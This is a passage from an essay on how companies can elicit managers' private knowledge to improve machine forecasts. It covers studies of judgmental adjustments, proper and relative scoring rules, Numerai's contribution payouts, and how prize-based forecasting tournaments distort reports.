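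That modest average combines adjustments with very different effects. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners make a large change only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Some of the small changes seemed intended to show that the planner was still doing the job. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then tire and approve the rest.

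Downward changes also helped much more than upward ones. At the three companies, over a third of upward changes were in the wrong direction, probably because planners shared their sales colleagues' enthusiasm. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning only the upward changes would have cut the average percentage error by more than 20 points. This measure somewhat exaggerates the benefit. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high has no such limit, so a few very optimistic forecasts can dominate the average. Downward changes also did better on median error, which is less sensitive to extremes.

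It makes more sense for a company to take this as a reason to be wary of adjustments toward the outcome people want than of upward adjustments in general. An upward adjustment is good news for a planner forecasting sales but bad news for a plant manager forecasting the chance of late castings.

The retailer's figures looked much worse because planners were often estimating the stock needed to keep shops from running out, which is deliberately higher than expected sales. Upward changes there doubled the average percentage error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and colleagues' introduction summarises a study by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, which also found that forecasters overestimate sales when they confuse a forecast with a plan. A plant manager could make the same mistake by saying 80% to mean "order a backup", so the question has to separate the chance of a late delivery from the decision about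 what to do.

The largest study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies, and its results are the most discouraging for anyone planning a contest. Adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

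The study counts against asking everybody for an adjustment on every question, though planners may still know something useful. If people change three-quarters of all forecasts and have real information about a small share of them, the useful changes will be hard to see among the rest. People may also feel they have to supply an adjustment. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who override an algorithm to protect their reputations. Less skilled workers have worse private information and so more reason to follow the algorithm, which makes following it look like a lack of skill. A contest should therefore make "nothing to add" the normal answer and keep each person's answers from their boss.

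### How much of an adjustment to believe

Even people with real private information tend to overrate it. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions of inflation, growth and other measures. They separated the part of each forecast revision that public news could explain from the part it could not. Forecasters overreacted to whatever caused the unexplained part, for almost every variable and horizon. They also stayed too close to their earlier forecasts. Overconfidence in private information can produce both errors, because forecasters who overrate what they know revise too much when they learn something new and are then slow to give up the resulting view. The unexplained part is only a rough measure of private information, since it may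 include some misreadings of public news.

This seems to conflict with Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding that participants adjusted too little when they knew something valuable. The most likely explanation is that people give strong and weak clues too similar a weight, which is too little for the strong ones and too much for the weak ones. Most of what a professional economist knows privately about next year's inflation is probably weak evidence.

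Either way, the company can correct the error after collecting the adjustments. If managers' adjustments average 10 castings in size but deliveries differ from the machine forecast by only 6 in the same direction, the company should count future adjustments at 60% of their stated size. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets improved planners' adjusted forecasts by correcting them for bias.

The right fraction also changes when the model does. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) analyses how far a forecaster should move on an extra private estimate. Let *P* be the variance that remains after the forecaster has used all the public information, and *v* the variance of the private estimate's error. In the standard case, where both are normally distributed, the best weight on the private estimate is

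*P* ÷ (*P* + *v*).

In the castings example, *P* is 100 and *v* is 25, so the weight on the manager's estimate is 0.8. If a better model reads the supplier's emails and cuts *P* to 25, that weight falls to 0.5, even though the manager is as well informed as before. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the old weight will give the manager's estimate too much influence on the forecast.

### Asking for the fact itself

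If a manager submits only an adjustment of −12 castings, the company can't tell what it is based on. If the manager adds that the supplier has dropped its night shift, somebody can check, and the model can apply the same fact to other orders from that supplier. Recording reasons and sources also exposes duplicates. Suppose five managers have all heard about the shift from the same driver, and each reports that the news multiplies the odds of lateness by sixteen. A company that treats the five reports as independent will multiply the odds by more than a million. If all five write down what they heard and from whom, the company can see that they are reporting the same evidence.

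On the other hand, the model may misinterpret the fact. The manager may remember that the supplier also dropped its night shift two summers ago and still delivered on time. And tacit knowledge, such as the manager's sense that the owner doesn't sound right, never gets written down. So the company should ask for the adjustment as well as the fact, and accept an adjustment without an explanation.

Companies are bad at recording reasons. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 mostly American forecasters, 69% said that their companies did it, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. Reasons are also easy to invent. Fildes and Goodwin repeat a story that on the day in December 2003 when news came of Saddam Hussein's capture, Bloomberg News used it to explain a rise in the price of US Treasury bonds and, half an hour later, a fall. It is better to ask for something that another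 person could verify, such as who said what and when, than for a theory of why deliveries will slip.

A file of such facts and their outcomes can also help people adjust forecasts. The *Forecasting* review mentions a study in which people made better adjustments after they received a database of what had happened in similar circumstances. With such a file, the plant manager could look up how often a dropped shift had led to a late order.

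Language models make this kind of record much easier to keep. A model can interview the manager for two minutes, asking when the driver mentioned the shift and whether the supplier has other customers to serve first, and write up the answers in a standard form. It should ask open questions, because a leading one ("Are you worried about the supplier's finances?") could lead the manager to repeat the model's own guess.

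Models can also look for knowledge that experts cannot put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) notes that traditional methods rely on experts to explain their own reasoning, and that analysing those explanations takes a lot of human effort. It instead uses language models to learn from what experts did in particular situations and to describe the knowledge behind those decisions in words, so that novices can use it. In the factory, a model could compare years of backup orders with the correspondence from the same weeks and perhaps find that the manager orders a backup whenever the owner stops answering emails on the day they arrive.

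This can recover only knowledge that leaves a trace in the records. If the manager reacted to the owner's voice on the phone and nobody recorded the call, the data will include the backup order but not the reason for it. A description that helps a novice doesn't necessarily improve a forecast, so the company should use later orders to test any rule the model finds.

It should also test whether the model reacts sensibly to the facts it receives. The experiment in the AI trading paper gives an AI forecaster a note with an estimate of a firm's next earnings surprise and a margin of error, then varies the estimate and measures how far the forecast moves. A company could do the same with notes saying that the supplier will be 5, 10 or 20 castings short, and compare how far the model's forecast moves with the weight from the formula.

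### Showing the machine forecast before or after

A manager who sees the machine forecast first has to mentally combine it with what he or she already knows, and people do this badly. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz of radiologists who received AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call the second error correlation neglect and include it in a model of a person who has private information and receives an AI's recommendation.

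The plant manager would make the same error by treating the model's 20% as new evidence and lowering their own estimate from 80% to 50%. The company can't reliably reverse this because it doesn't know the manager's original estimate. Seeing another forecast also halved the information that people added in one experiment, and a manager who has just read a plausible number has less reason to phone the supplier.

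Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This is a serious objection to showing people a forecast and letting them decide, but a weaker one to a contest in which the manager supplies one input and the company combines it with the others.

Showing people the machine forecast can still help them notice what the model has missed. If the model gives a 2% chance of a late order from a supplier that closed last week, the manager will see at once that it hasn't accounted for the closure. The closure may be so obvious that the manager had assumed it was included, and a list of inputs might not have revealed the gap. Showing the forecast after the manager has answered keeps this benefit, provided that the company saves the manager's answers from both before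 and after seeing it.

Questions that stay open for weeks need more care, because each week's first answer comes after the previous week's second answer. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) models two experts who each report twice and care about looking competent. Learning after the first report that the other expert agrees can keep an expert from reporting new evidence against her forecast. The decision maker then misses that evidence even if every report is visible. The paper's remedy is to disclose some agreements but no disagreements during revision. An expert who hears nothing then doubts her first forecast and is more willing to report what she has learned. The model concerns human peers, but a machine forecast that matches the manager's could similarly discourage the manager from reporting contrary evidence. A simpler precaution is to ask for new facts each time before showing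 the latest machine forecast.

A company could put this together as follows:

1. Define the event exactly, and ask about its probability separately from any decision to order a backup.
2. Show the manager what the model has used and up to what date, but not its forecast.
3. Ask whether the manager knows anything relevant that is missing. "Nothing to add" ends the exercise.
4. Ask for the adjustment, and save it.
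5. Ask for the fact behind it, who it came from and when, and allow "I can't explain it".
6. Show the machine forecast, invite a correction, and save that separately.
7. Scale the adjustment by what past adjustments have been worth before adding it to the forecast.

The experiments support the second and fourth steps most directly, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. The adjustment comes before the explanation so that managers with only a hunch don't talk themselves out of it. If the company cannot say even roughly what its model uses, it should ask for a full forecast at the fourth step and accept that errors about public data will obscure more of the manager's knowledge.

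## Paying people for what the model lacks

A company that asks managers to adjust a machine forecast needs to pay them for improving it and pay nothing for repeating it. It can do both by basing payment on the relative score, which is a manager's score minus the machine forecast's score on the same question.

Suppose the machine forecast for an event is 60%, a manager believes the chance is 80%, and the company pays $100 per nat of relative log score. If the manager reports 80% and the event happens, the manager gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or $28.77. If it doesn't happen, the result is 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), a loss of $69.31. Given an 80% chance of the gain and a 20% chance of the loss, the manager expects to make $9.15.

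| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (copying the machine) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | $15.42 | −$28.77 | $6.58 |
| 80% | $28.77 | −$69.31 | $9.15 |
| 95% | $45.95 | −$207.94 | −$4.83 |

Honest reporting is still the manager's best strategy because the report doesn't affect the machine's score, so subtracting that score lowers the manager's score by the same amount whatever the manager reports. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point more generally, that a proper scoring rule stays proper if you add any term that depends only on the outcome.

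If *p* is what a person believes and *m* is the machine forecast, an honest person expects to earn

*p* ln(*p*/*m*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*)) nats.

Under the Brier score, the expected gain is (*p* − *m*)². In both cases, small disagreements earn almost nothing. A manager who believes 62% when the machine forecast is 60% expects to earn 8 cents. Such small rewards are useful because planners' small adjustments have often made forecasts worse.

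The manager can answer without seeing the machine forecast. The company can ask the manager to suppose that half of all such orders come late, ask how likely this one is to be late, and pay the relative score of the forecast it calculates from the answer. As long as the manager trusts that the model's forecast correctly reflects its evidence, the manager does best by answering honestly, whatever that forecast is.

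If the company scales adjustments down before using them, it should still base payment on the unscaled number. Otherwise, a manager who knows the company halves adjustments and wants to move the forecast by 10 points will ask for 20.

A relative score also gives people a reason to withhold information from the model. If the manager reports that the supplier has dropped its night shift, the model can use that fact on the next order, and the manager's advantage disappears. The company could correct this by scoring the manager, for a few more months, against the forecast the model would have made without the fact.

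### Paying for research

The $9.15 rewards a belief that the manager already holds. Getting private information usually takes effort, such as a phone call to the supplier. A proper rule makes honest reporting worthwhile whatever the manager believes, but it may pay too little to justify the call.

Suppose the manager has not yet called about the castings order and has no reason to doubt the machine's 20% forecast. The call has a one-in-five chance of revealing warning signs, which would raise the manager's estimate to 80%. Otherwise, the estimate would fall to 5%. At $100 per nat, the manager expects to earn $24.15 by calling and nothing without calling. A manager who values the time the call takes at $50 won't call unless the company pays at least $207 per nat.

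If the company can't pay more, it can choose a rule that gives more of its reward for research. Every proper rule has a convex curve *H* that gives an honest person's expected score at each belief. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) measure the reward for research as the average height of the curve at the beliefs a person might reach through research, minus its height at the starting belief. A straight line would give no reward, and the reward grows as the curve bends more over the range where research moves the belief.

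For a single decision about whether to do the research, with a limit on how much payments can vary, Li and colleagues find that the best curve is a V with its tip at the starting belief. In a contest that starts from a machine forecast, this amounts to offering a fixed-size bet at the machine's odds and letting the person choose a side. On the castings order, a manager who reports anything above 20% might win $50 if the order is late and lose $12.50 if it is on time. A report below 20% reverses the bet, and a report of exactly 20% pays nothing.

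Under these terms the phone call is worth $15 to the manager. Under a Brier rule with the same $100 limit on how much payments for a given outcome can differ, it is worth only $9. The difference is greater when research reveals less. If the machine forecast is 50% and the research would move it to 40% or 60%, the research is worth $10 under the V-shaped rule and $1 under the Brier rule.

The V-shaped rule requires only the starting belief, which the machine forecast supplies. But it is proper, not strictly proper. A manager who believes 21% earns as much by reporting 80% as by reporting 21%, so the company learns which way to move the forecast but not how far. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this while barely weakening the incentive. The company could therefore add a small relative Brier payment to the bet.

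They also find that adding up separate scores for many questions can waste most of the incentive. Suppose one round of research covers forty suppliers but usually reveals something about only one. If the company splits a fixed maximum payment across forty scores, it pays very little for that discovery. It does better to let the manager do the research and then choose which forecast is scored.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers an expert who can keep researching for as long as it pays. The expert has to forecast the toss of a coin that may be biased, and can first make practice tosses at a cost of *c* each. For a coin that lands heads with probability *x*, the expert stops after about

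√(*x*(1 − *x*)*H*″(*x*) / 2*c*) tosses,

where *H*″ is the curvature of the expected-score curve. Neyman then ranks rules by an "incentivization index",

∫ [*x*(1 − *x*) / *H*″(*x*)]^(ℓ/4) d*x*, taken from 0 to 1,

where ℓ sets how heavily large errors count. When tosses are cheap, a rule with a lower index leads to smaller errors. Before comparing rules, Neyman scales them so that an expert who knows the bias exactly expects the same payment under each, and one who makes no tosses gets nothing.

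For each ℓ that Neyman examines, some well-known rule comes close to the optimum. The log rule nearly minimises the average fourth power of the error, while the Brier rule does well when large errors matter much more than small ones. For squared error, the best rules penalise confident mistakes more harshly than the log rule. Under the log rule, *x*(1 − *x*)*H*″(*x*) is constant, so the expert tosses every coin about the same number of times. This helps explain why Chen and Yu find the log rule best in the worst case when evidence arrives as a series of yes-or-no observations. They find the Brier rule best for a broader class of estimates from large samples.

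In Neyman's model, halving the error takes sixteen times the payment, because the number of tosses grows with the square root of the payment and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses. A plant manager's decision about one phone call looks more like the single decision that Li and colleagues study, where the choice of rule can matter a lot.

Research can also take weeks. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) models an analyst who searches for a sign, such as a red flag in a company's accounts, and may find nothing. Paying for one final report is enough if a discovery settles the question, if discoveries can point in only one direction, or if finding nothing leaves the analyst's belief unchanged. In other cases, the payment may have to depend on when the analyst reports. The payment should never rise over time for an analyst who has found nothing,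 because the analyst could then stop working, wait for the higher payment and lie.

### How Numerai pays for contribution

Numerai probably runs the largest working contest that pays for new information. It runs a hedge fund that trades on stock predictions from outside data scientists. Thousands of models compete, according to Numerai's *NumerCon 2026*, and Numerai paid out $251,232 in March 2026. It combines the predictions into a Meta Model, an average weighted by how much of Numerai's cryptocurrency, NMR, each participant has put at risk. Most entries come from machine-learning models, so the contest is better evidence about payment rules than about human knowledge.

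Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the calculation:

1. Rank the stocks by the participant's predictions, and do the same for the Meta Model.
2. Convert both sets of ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Subtract from the participant's numbers the part that the Meta Model explains.
4. Multiply what remains by the target, a measure of how well each stock went on to do compared with the average, and take the average over all the stocks. The result is the covariance.

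Suppose there are eight stocks and each forecaster rates four high and four low. The first two steps turn these ratings into +1 and −1. The participant agrees with the Meta Model on every stock except D and E, so the correlation between the two forecasts is 0.5. The third step therefore subtracts half of the Meta Model's number for each stock from the participant's number for that stock.

| Stocks | Meta Model | Participant | Remainder | Target |
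|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| D | +1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| E | −1 | +1 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| F | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| G and H | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The average product of the last two columns is 0.156, so the participant made a positive contribution. (Real scores are far smaller.) If D had gone up and E down by the same amounts, the participant's predictions would still have a positive covariance with the target, 0.063, because they were right about A, B, G and H. But the contribution would be −0.031, because the participant was wrong on both stocks where the two forecasts differed. A participant who copied the Meta Model would have a remainder of zero for every stock and score zero in both cases.

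Numerai doesn't pay for contribution alone. Under Numerai's *Staking* rules, rounds opening since 6 November 2026 pay

8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC

as a fraction of the participant's stake. Numerai's *Scoring* defines NCORR as the correlation of the predictions with the target, and NMMC as the contribution to the Meta Model, both after removing the effect of a set of known signals. A participant who scores 0.01 on the first and 0.005 on the second earns 24% of the stake. Scoring takes 60 trading days, and a participant can gain up to 200% of the stake or lose all of it.

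### Why Numerai changed its rules

Numerai has paid for contribution in several ways. An earlier version of MMC was flawed because the fund does not trade directly on the Meta Model. A program called an optimizer turns the Meta Model into a portfolio and limits certain risks, so a signal can look useful but have little effect on what the fund buys. Numerai therefore introduced True Contribution, an estimate of how much the portfolio's return would change if a participant's stake rose slightly. Numerai calculated it by differentiating through the optimizer 100 times, each time with a random half of the stakes removed, and averaging the results.

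True Contribution was closest to what the fund cared about, but participants couldn't calculate it themselves. It also changed with the optimizer's settings, which differed between Numerai's two funds, and with the size of the funds. *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* announced a return to MMC with a new target that already included most of the optimizer's adjustments.

The announcement also described a worse problem, which was that participants could choose which score to stake on, and many of the largest stakers chose only plain correlation with the target. Some of them had persistently made the fund's portfolio worse but lost almost nothing. The average stake had returned 30.65% over a year in which the fund did poorly. One participant calculated that the fifty largest stakes accounted for 63% of the Meta Model, and that below-average performers held most of that share.

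Other participants objected to a payment based only on contribution. They expected everyone to retrain their models each round to chase whatever the Meta Model had just missed, making the Meta Model swing back and forth. Numerai kept some pay for plain correlation after all. CoE Numerai Newsletter's *Meme of the Month* reports that from 2 January 2024 the payment was based on 0.5 times correlation plus 2 times contribution (MMC), and participants could not choose the weights. Numerai has since changed the weights three times, always giving contribution three to five times the weight of correlation.

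### Is the contribution measure proper?

Contribution equals the covariance of the participant's forecast with the target, minus the product of the Meta Model's covariance with the target and the correlation between the two forecasts. It shows whether adding a little of the participant's forecast would improve the Meta Model, much as *M* does for combination value. But it is not a proper scoring rule, because a participant who cares only about this score would do better to submit something other than an honest forecast of all the stocks.

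In the example, the participant would earn more by submitting the "Remainder" column, which would earn about 0.180 after ranking and normalising, instead of 0.156. Normalising gives every submission the same overall size, and any part of that size used to agree with the Meta Model earns nothing. The current mix also pays for correlation, so the best submission is somewhere between an honest forecast and the remainder. Participants already take advantage of this. Noptus' *Numerai Weekly Champion v4* (2026) publishes a model that its owner uses for live entries and that includes a component trained on residuals.

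The second step, fixing the submission's size, is still essential because contribution is linear in the submission. Without it, a participant could double their score by doubling every number. The Brier score needs no such limit because its penalty grows with the square of the error. But once every submission has the same size, participants can express their overall confidence only through their stake.

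None of this hurts Numerai much, since it wants to buy the remainder. It would be a serious problem for a company that asks managers about late deliveries and wants to read their answers as probabilities, so that company should use the relative log or Brier score instead.

A participant with a large stake faces a different problem, because the Meta Model already includes that participant's predictions. In the forum thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, one participant called it unfair to pay only for further improvement, not for what a model has already contributed. The reply was that most stakes are too small for this to matter, and that removing each participant from the Meta Model before scoring would prevent people from calculating their own scores. A company has less reason to accept this compromise. If it updates its model with a manager's answer, it should score the manager against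 the forecast from before the update.

### Who bears the losses

The relative log score charged the manager $69.31 for an honest forecast that turned out wrong. Few employees would accept that, but forgiving the losses removes the incentive to be honest. The manager, who believes the probability is 80%, would then do best to report 100%. A clerk who knows nothing beyond the machine's 60% would do best to report 0%, for a 40% chance of winning $91.63. The clerk would earn $36.65 on average, four times what the informed manager expects under the original rule.

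A proper rule cannot reward information if it pays nothing for copying the machine forecast and never charges anyone. Under a proper rule, people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. If copying pays nothing, someone who believes the machine forecast must therefore expect to earn nothing or less from any other report. If payments are also never negative, they must all be zero, even for people who know something the model lacks. A prize for the top scorer avoids charging the losers, but it gives people a reason to distort their reports.

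Numerai requires a deposit in NMR before a participant's predictions get any weight in its Meta Model, though anyone can enter without one and receive scores. It destroys the NMR that participants lose, so it has no direct interest in their losing. Deposits keep out people who don't believe in their own forecasts, but also well-informed people who have no money to spare. Several participants warned that even people with good models would eventually go broke if Numerai forced them to risk too much in each round.

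An employer could give each manager a starting credit of, say, $500 and pay out whatever is left at the end of the year. Managers who always copy the machine forecast would keep the whole $500, an expense the employer accepts so that no one has to risk their own money. The employer should limit reports to between 5% and 95%. It should also let managers answer a question only if their remaining credit covers the largest possible loss, because a manager with $10 left would otherwise have little to lose by gambling.

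Some managers will still report less than they believe, because copying the model is safe and an 80% forecast carries a one-in-five chance of losing $69.31. The company can reduce this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, the kind of reward Li and Libgober study. Someone who cares only about winning the prize always prefers a higher chance of it, so they no longer have a reason to shade their forecast out of caution.

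Numerai also reduces positive payouts, but not losses, for participants whose distinctive predictions change a lot from round to round. At an average change of 0.3 on Numerai's scale, a participant keeps 24% of any gain. A fund has good reason to prefer stable predictions because trading costs money. A company that collects forecasts from its managers should not copy this rule, because it wants a plant manager to change a forecast sharply when a phone call brings new information.

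### Duplicate accounts and borrowed forecasts

If the company pays $100 per nat to each account, a manager with ten accounts expects $91.50 for information worth $9.15. A company can prevent this by giving each employee one login, but an open contest can't easily do so. Numerai's payments are proportional to the stake, so splitting a stake among ten accounts normally gains nothing.

The new limits on gains and losses create an exception. If someone enters opposite predictions from two accounts with equal stakes, the scores cancel out unless they are very large. If the formula gives +150% for one account and −150% for the other, the first gains 150% of its stake and the second loses only 100%, leaving a sure profit of half a stake. Until November, both limits were 100%, so the pair would have broken even. Scores this large are probably rare, but a contest that limits losses should still check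 for linked accounts.

SignalNet's *Payout System* describes a smaller project that compares every pair of submissions and penalizes those that are too similar. This catches simple copying, but people can evade it by adding noise, and it may punish two people who reached the same conclusion independently. It also does nothing about five managers who heard about the night shift from the same driver. Each would earn the full relative score, so the company would pay five times for one fact. A market scoring rule avoids this by paying each person only for the change they make to the current forecast.

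People may also submit another AI's forecast as their own. Numerai accepts this, and now provides tools for AI agents to do the whole research process, because an outside AI that improves the Meta Model is as useful to the fund as a person who does. But a company trying to learn what its managers know wastes money if it pays them for copied forecasts. Suppose the company's machine forecast is 60%, another AI system's is 70%, and 70% is the better reading of the public evidence. A manager who copies the 70% can expect to earn $2.16 per question without knowing anything about the supplier.

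Banning such help would be hard to enforce. The company would do better to get forecasts from the leading AI systems itself, combine them, and use the result as the machine forecast. If that raises the machine forecast to 70%, a manager who copies it earns nothing. The manager who believes 80% now expects $2.57 instead of $9.15, because the company no longer pays for the part of the disagreement that a machine could have supplied. Numerai made a similar correction in two of its other contests. According to its *Using the SWMM for MMC*, Numerai began measuring contribution against the stake-weighted average of submissions in February 2025, because that average was more accurate than the equal-weighted one it had used before.

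The company should also rerun its AI systems just before the manager answers. If the machine forecast is a week old, the manager can make money by asking a chatbot for the latest news.

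## Prizes for the top forecasters and how they distort reports

Paying managers a relative score produces many small payments, some of them losses. Most contests instead give a prize to whoever has the best total score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that a single large prize attracts attention, as Netflix's $1 million for predicting film ratings did, and is cheaper to pay out. But a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who want the best expected score, and someone competing for a prize wants the best chance of finishing first.

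Suppose 100 employees forecast whether an order will be late. The employee with the best Brier score wins $10,000, and the company draws lots to break ties. Ninety-nine report a 70% chance, and the last entrant also believes the chance is 70%.

| Last entrant's report | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2100 | 1% |
| 71% | 0.2101 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.3000 | 70% |

An honest report of 70% ties with the other 99. A report of 100% beats them all if the order is late, even though its expected score is much worse. A report of 71% would also beat honest rivals, but rivals who see this will report 72% or more, and only 100% can't be exceeded. Once enough people report 100%, a report of 0% has a better chance of winning. If 70 people report 100% and 30 report 0%, each again has a 1% chance, and nobody gains by switching. The average report is still 70%, but the individual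 reports are useless. A plant manager who knows that the supplier has dropped its night shift also reports 100%, and the company can't tell that report from the others.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found a milder version of this distortion in a model of two forecasters who care partly about their scores and partly about beating each other. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 100%. A company that knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it, but in practice it would have to guess.

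Real contestants do this too. In 2017 Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, ran one on the US college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

### When entrants consult the same model

Honest forecasts tend to be similar when people work from the same evidence, and a shared AI model can make them almost identical. Suppose a contest has 100 questions, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the model correctly gives 50% every time. Ninety-nine entrants copy it, and each finishes with a total Brier score of exactly 25. If the last entrant also copies it, their chance of winning is 1%. If they instead move each forecast to 49% or 51% at random, their chance rises to 46%, because they win whenever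 more than half of the moves are in the right direction. These random moves add no information, and they worsen the entrant's expected total score by only 0.01.

Having real private information does little to protect a forecaster from losing to people who gamble on extreme reports. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that an order will be late, and the plant manager has good reason to believe the chance is 94%. If the manager reports 94% and the order is late, she outscores everyone who copied the model but loses to a clerk who knows nothing about the supplier and reported 100%.

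Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are close in skill and each is sufficiently unsure what the other will report. A model that everybody consults removes much of that uncertainty.

Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) modelled a contest to guess a number, in which each forecaster has one piece of shared information and one private piece. In their model, competing for a prize makes forecasters exaggerate their private information, and their average is more accurate than the average of honest forecasts, probably because a plain average gives the shared information too much weight. But the organiser can correct for this without relying on exaggeration. Witkowski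 and colleagues point out that the best methods of combining forecasts consistently beat a plain average and can take advantage of honest reports. Lichtendahl and colleagues also find that forecasters start to randomise as their private information becomes more alike, so if most entrants have only what the same chatbot told them, their forecasts will contain a good deal of noise.

### Luck in a large tournament

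The most accurate forecaster can easily lose even if everyone is honest. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019), simulated contestants answer 100 questions whose true probabilities range from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts are randomly too high or too low, by an amount typical of that contestant. A perfect forecaster beats one with a typical error of 5 percentage points 73% of the time, and one with a typical error of 10 points 87% of the time.

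Aldous then put 300 contestants in one tournament, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the top-ranked forecasters never won.

The best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score, as if they were a single contestant. Less accurate forecasters' probabilities vary more, and a few happen to err mostly toward the actual outcomes. In the contest with 100 coin tosses, someone who says 40% or 60% at random has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster's score of 25. Against 99 such rivals, the perfect forecaster would come first less than once in a million contests.

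Real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, which leaves fewer lucky outliers than in Aldous's model, where contestants' errors are independent. His result also weakens when no contestant is close to perfect. With typical errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though less reliably than one might expect. The result is still a good reason to doubt that a single top prize, or the $200,000 in prizes that IARPA offered in 2018, would go to the best forecasters.

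More questions reduce the role of luck, but slowly. According to *Who has the best probabilities*, the 40%-or-60% forecaster has about a 2% chance of beating the perfect one over 400 coin-toss questions. With 99 such rivals, about two would still finish ahead on average. The perfect forecaster would need roughly 1,100 questions for a 95% chance of beating them all.

Adding more questions doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose an entrant knows that every event has a 90% chance of happening, while the rivals report 50% for every event. An entrant who reports 90% wins if more than 70% of the events happen. One who reports 70% has a worse expected score but wins if more than 60% of them happen. Over 12 questions, reporting 70% instead of 90% raises the chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%. Monroe and colleagues prove that a clear leader can have this incentive to misreport however many questions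 there are. The gain soon becomes tiny, because an honest leader would almost always win a long contest anyway, but the organiser still receives a report of 70% from someone who believes 90%.

### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can be strictly truthful if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while a person can hold infinitely many beliefs, so honest reporting can't be the single best choice for every belief. They therefore choose the winner by a lottery that gives better forecasters a higher chance of winning.

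Let *S* be 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. With *n* entrants and one question, entrant *i* wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*S*ᵢ − the average *S* of the other entrants).

In the contest with 99 rivals who all report 70%, an honest entrant has a 1% chance of winning whether or not the order is late. An entrant who reports 100% has a 1.09% chance if it is late and a 0.49% chance if it is on time. If the order has a 70% chance of being late, that averages 0.91%, so exaggerating no longer improves the chance of winning.

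The formula adapts a payment rule from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which compares each forecaster's score with the average of the others' scores. As with the relative score, honesty remains the best strategy because the entrant can't affect the number subtracted. The differences from the average cancel out across entrants, so their chances of winning add up to 1. Giving each entrant a chance equal to their share of the total score would not keep honesty the best strategy. The total depends on the outcome, so a point would raise an entrant's chance more under one outcome than the other.

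For a contest with many questions, the organiser can average each entrant's chances of winning across the questions and hold one draw. Entrants then do best by reporting truthfully, even if the questions are related, but no entrant's chance can exceed 2/*n*, which is 2% in a field of 100. The organiser can instead hold a separate draw on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most draws. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

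Separate draws encourage truthful forecasts only if entrants believe that the questions' outcomes are independent. Suppose a port strike would delay most orders, and a manager expects a colleague who knows the docks to win if a strike happens. The manager's forecasts affect the manager's chance of winning mainly if there is no strike, so the manager does better to forecast as if there won't be a strike. The company would then underestimate the probability that orders will be late.

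### How many questions a draw needs

Separate draws are also a very slow way to find a good forecaster. Suppose one entrant is always right and the other 99 are always completely wrong. The perfect entrant has a 2% chance of winning each draw, so over 100 draws they would win about two, and at least one of the others would usually win more by luck. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) use a case like this in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* to show that the number of questions has to grow roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of entrants.

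They propose holding one draw at the end, with each entrant's chance proportional to

exp(η × total *S*),

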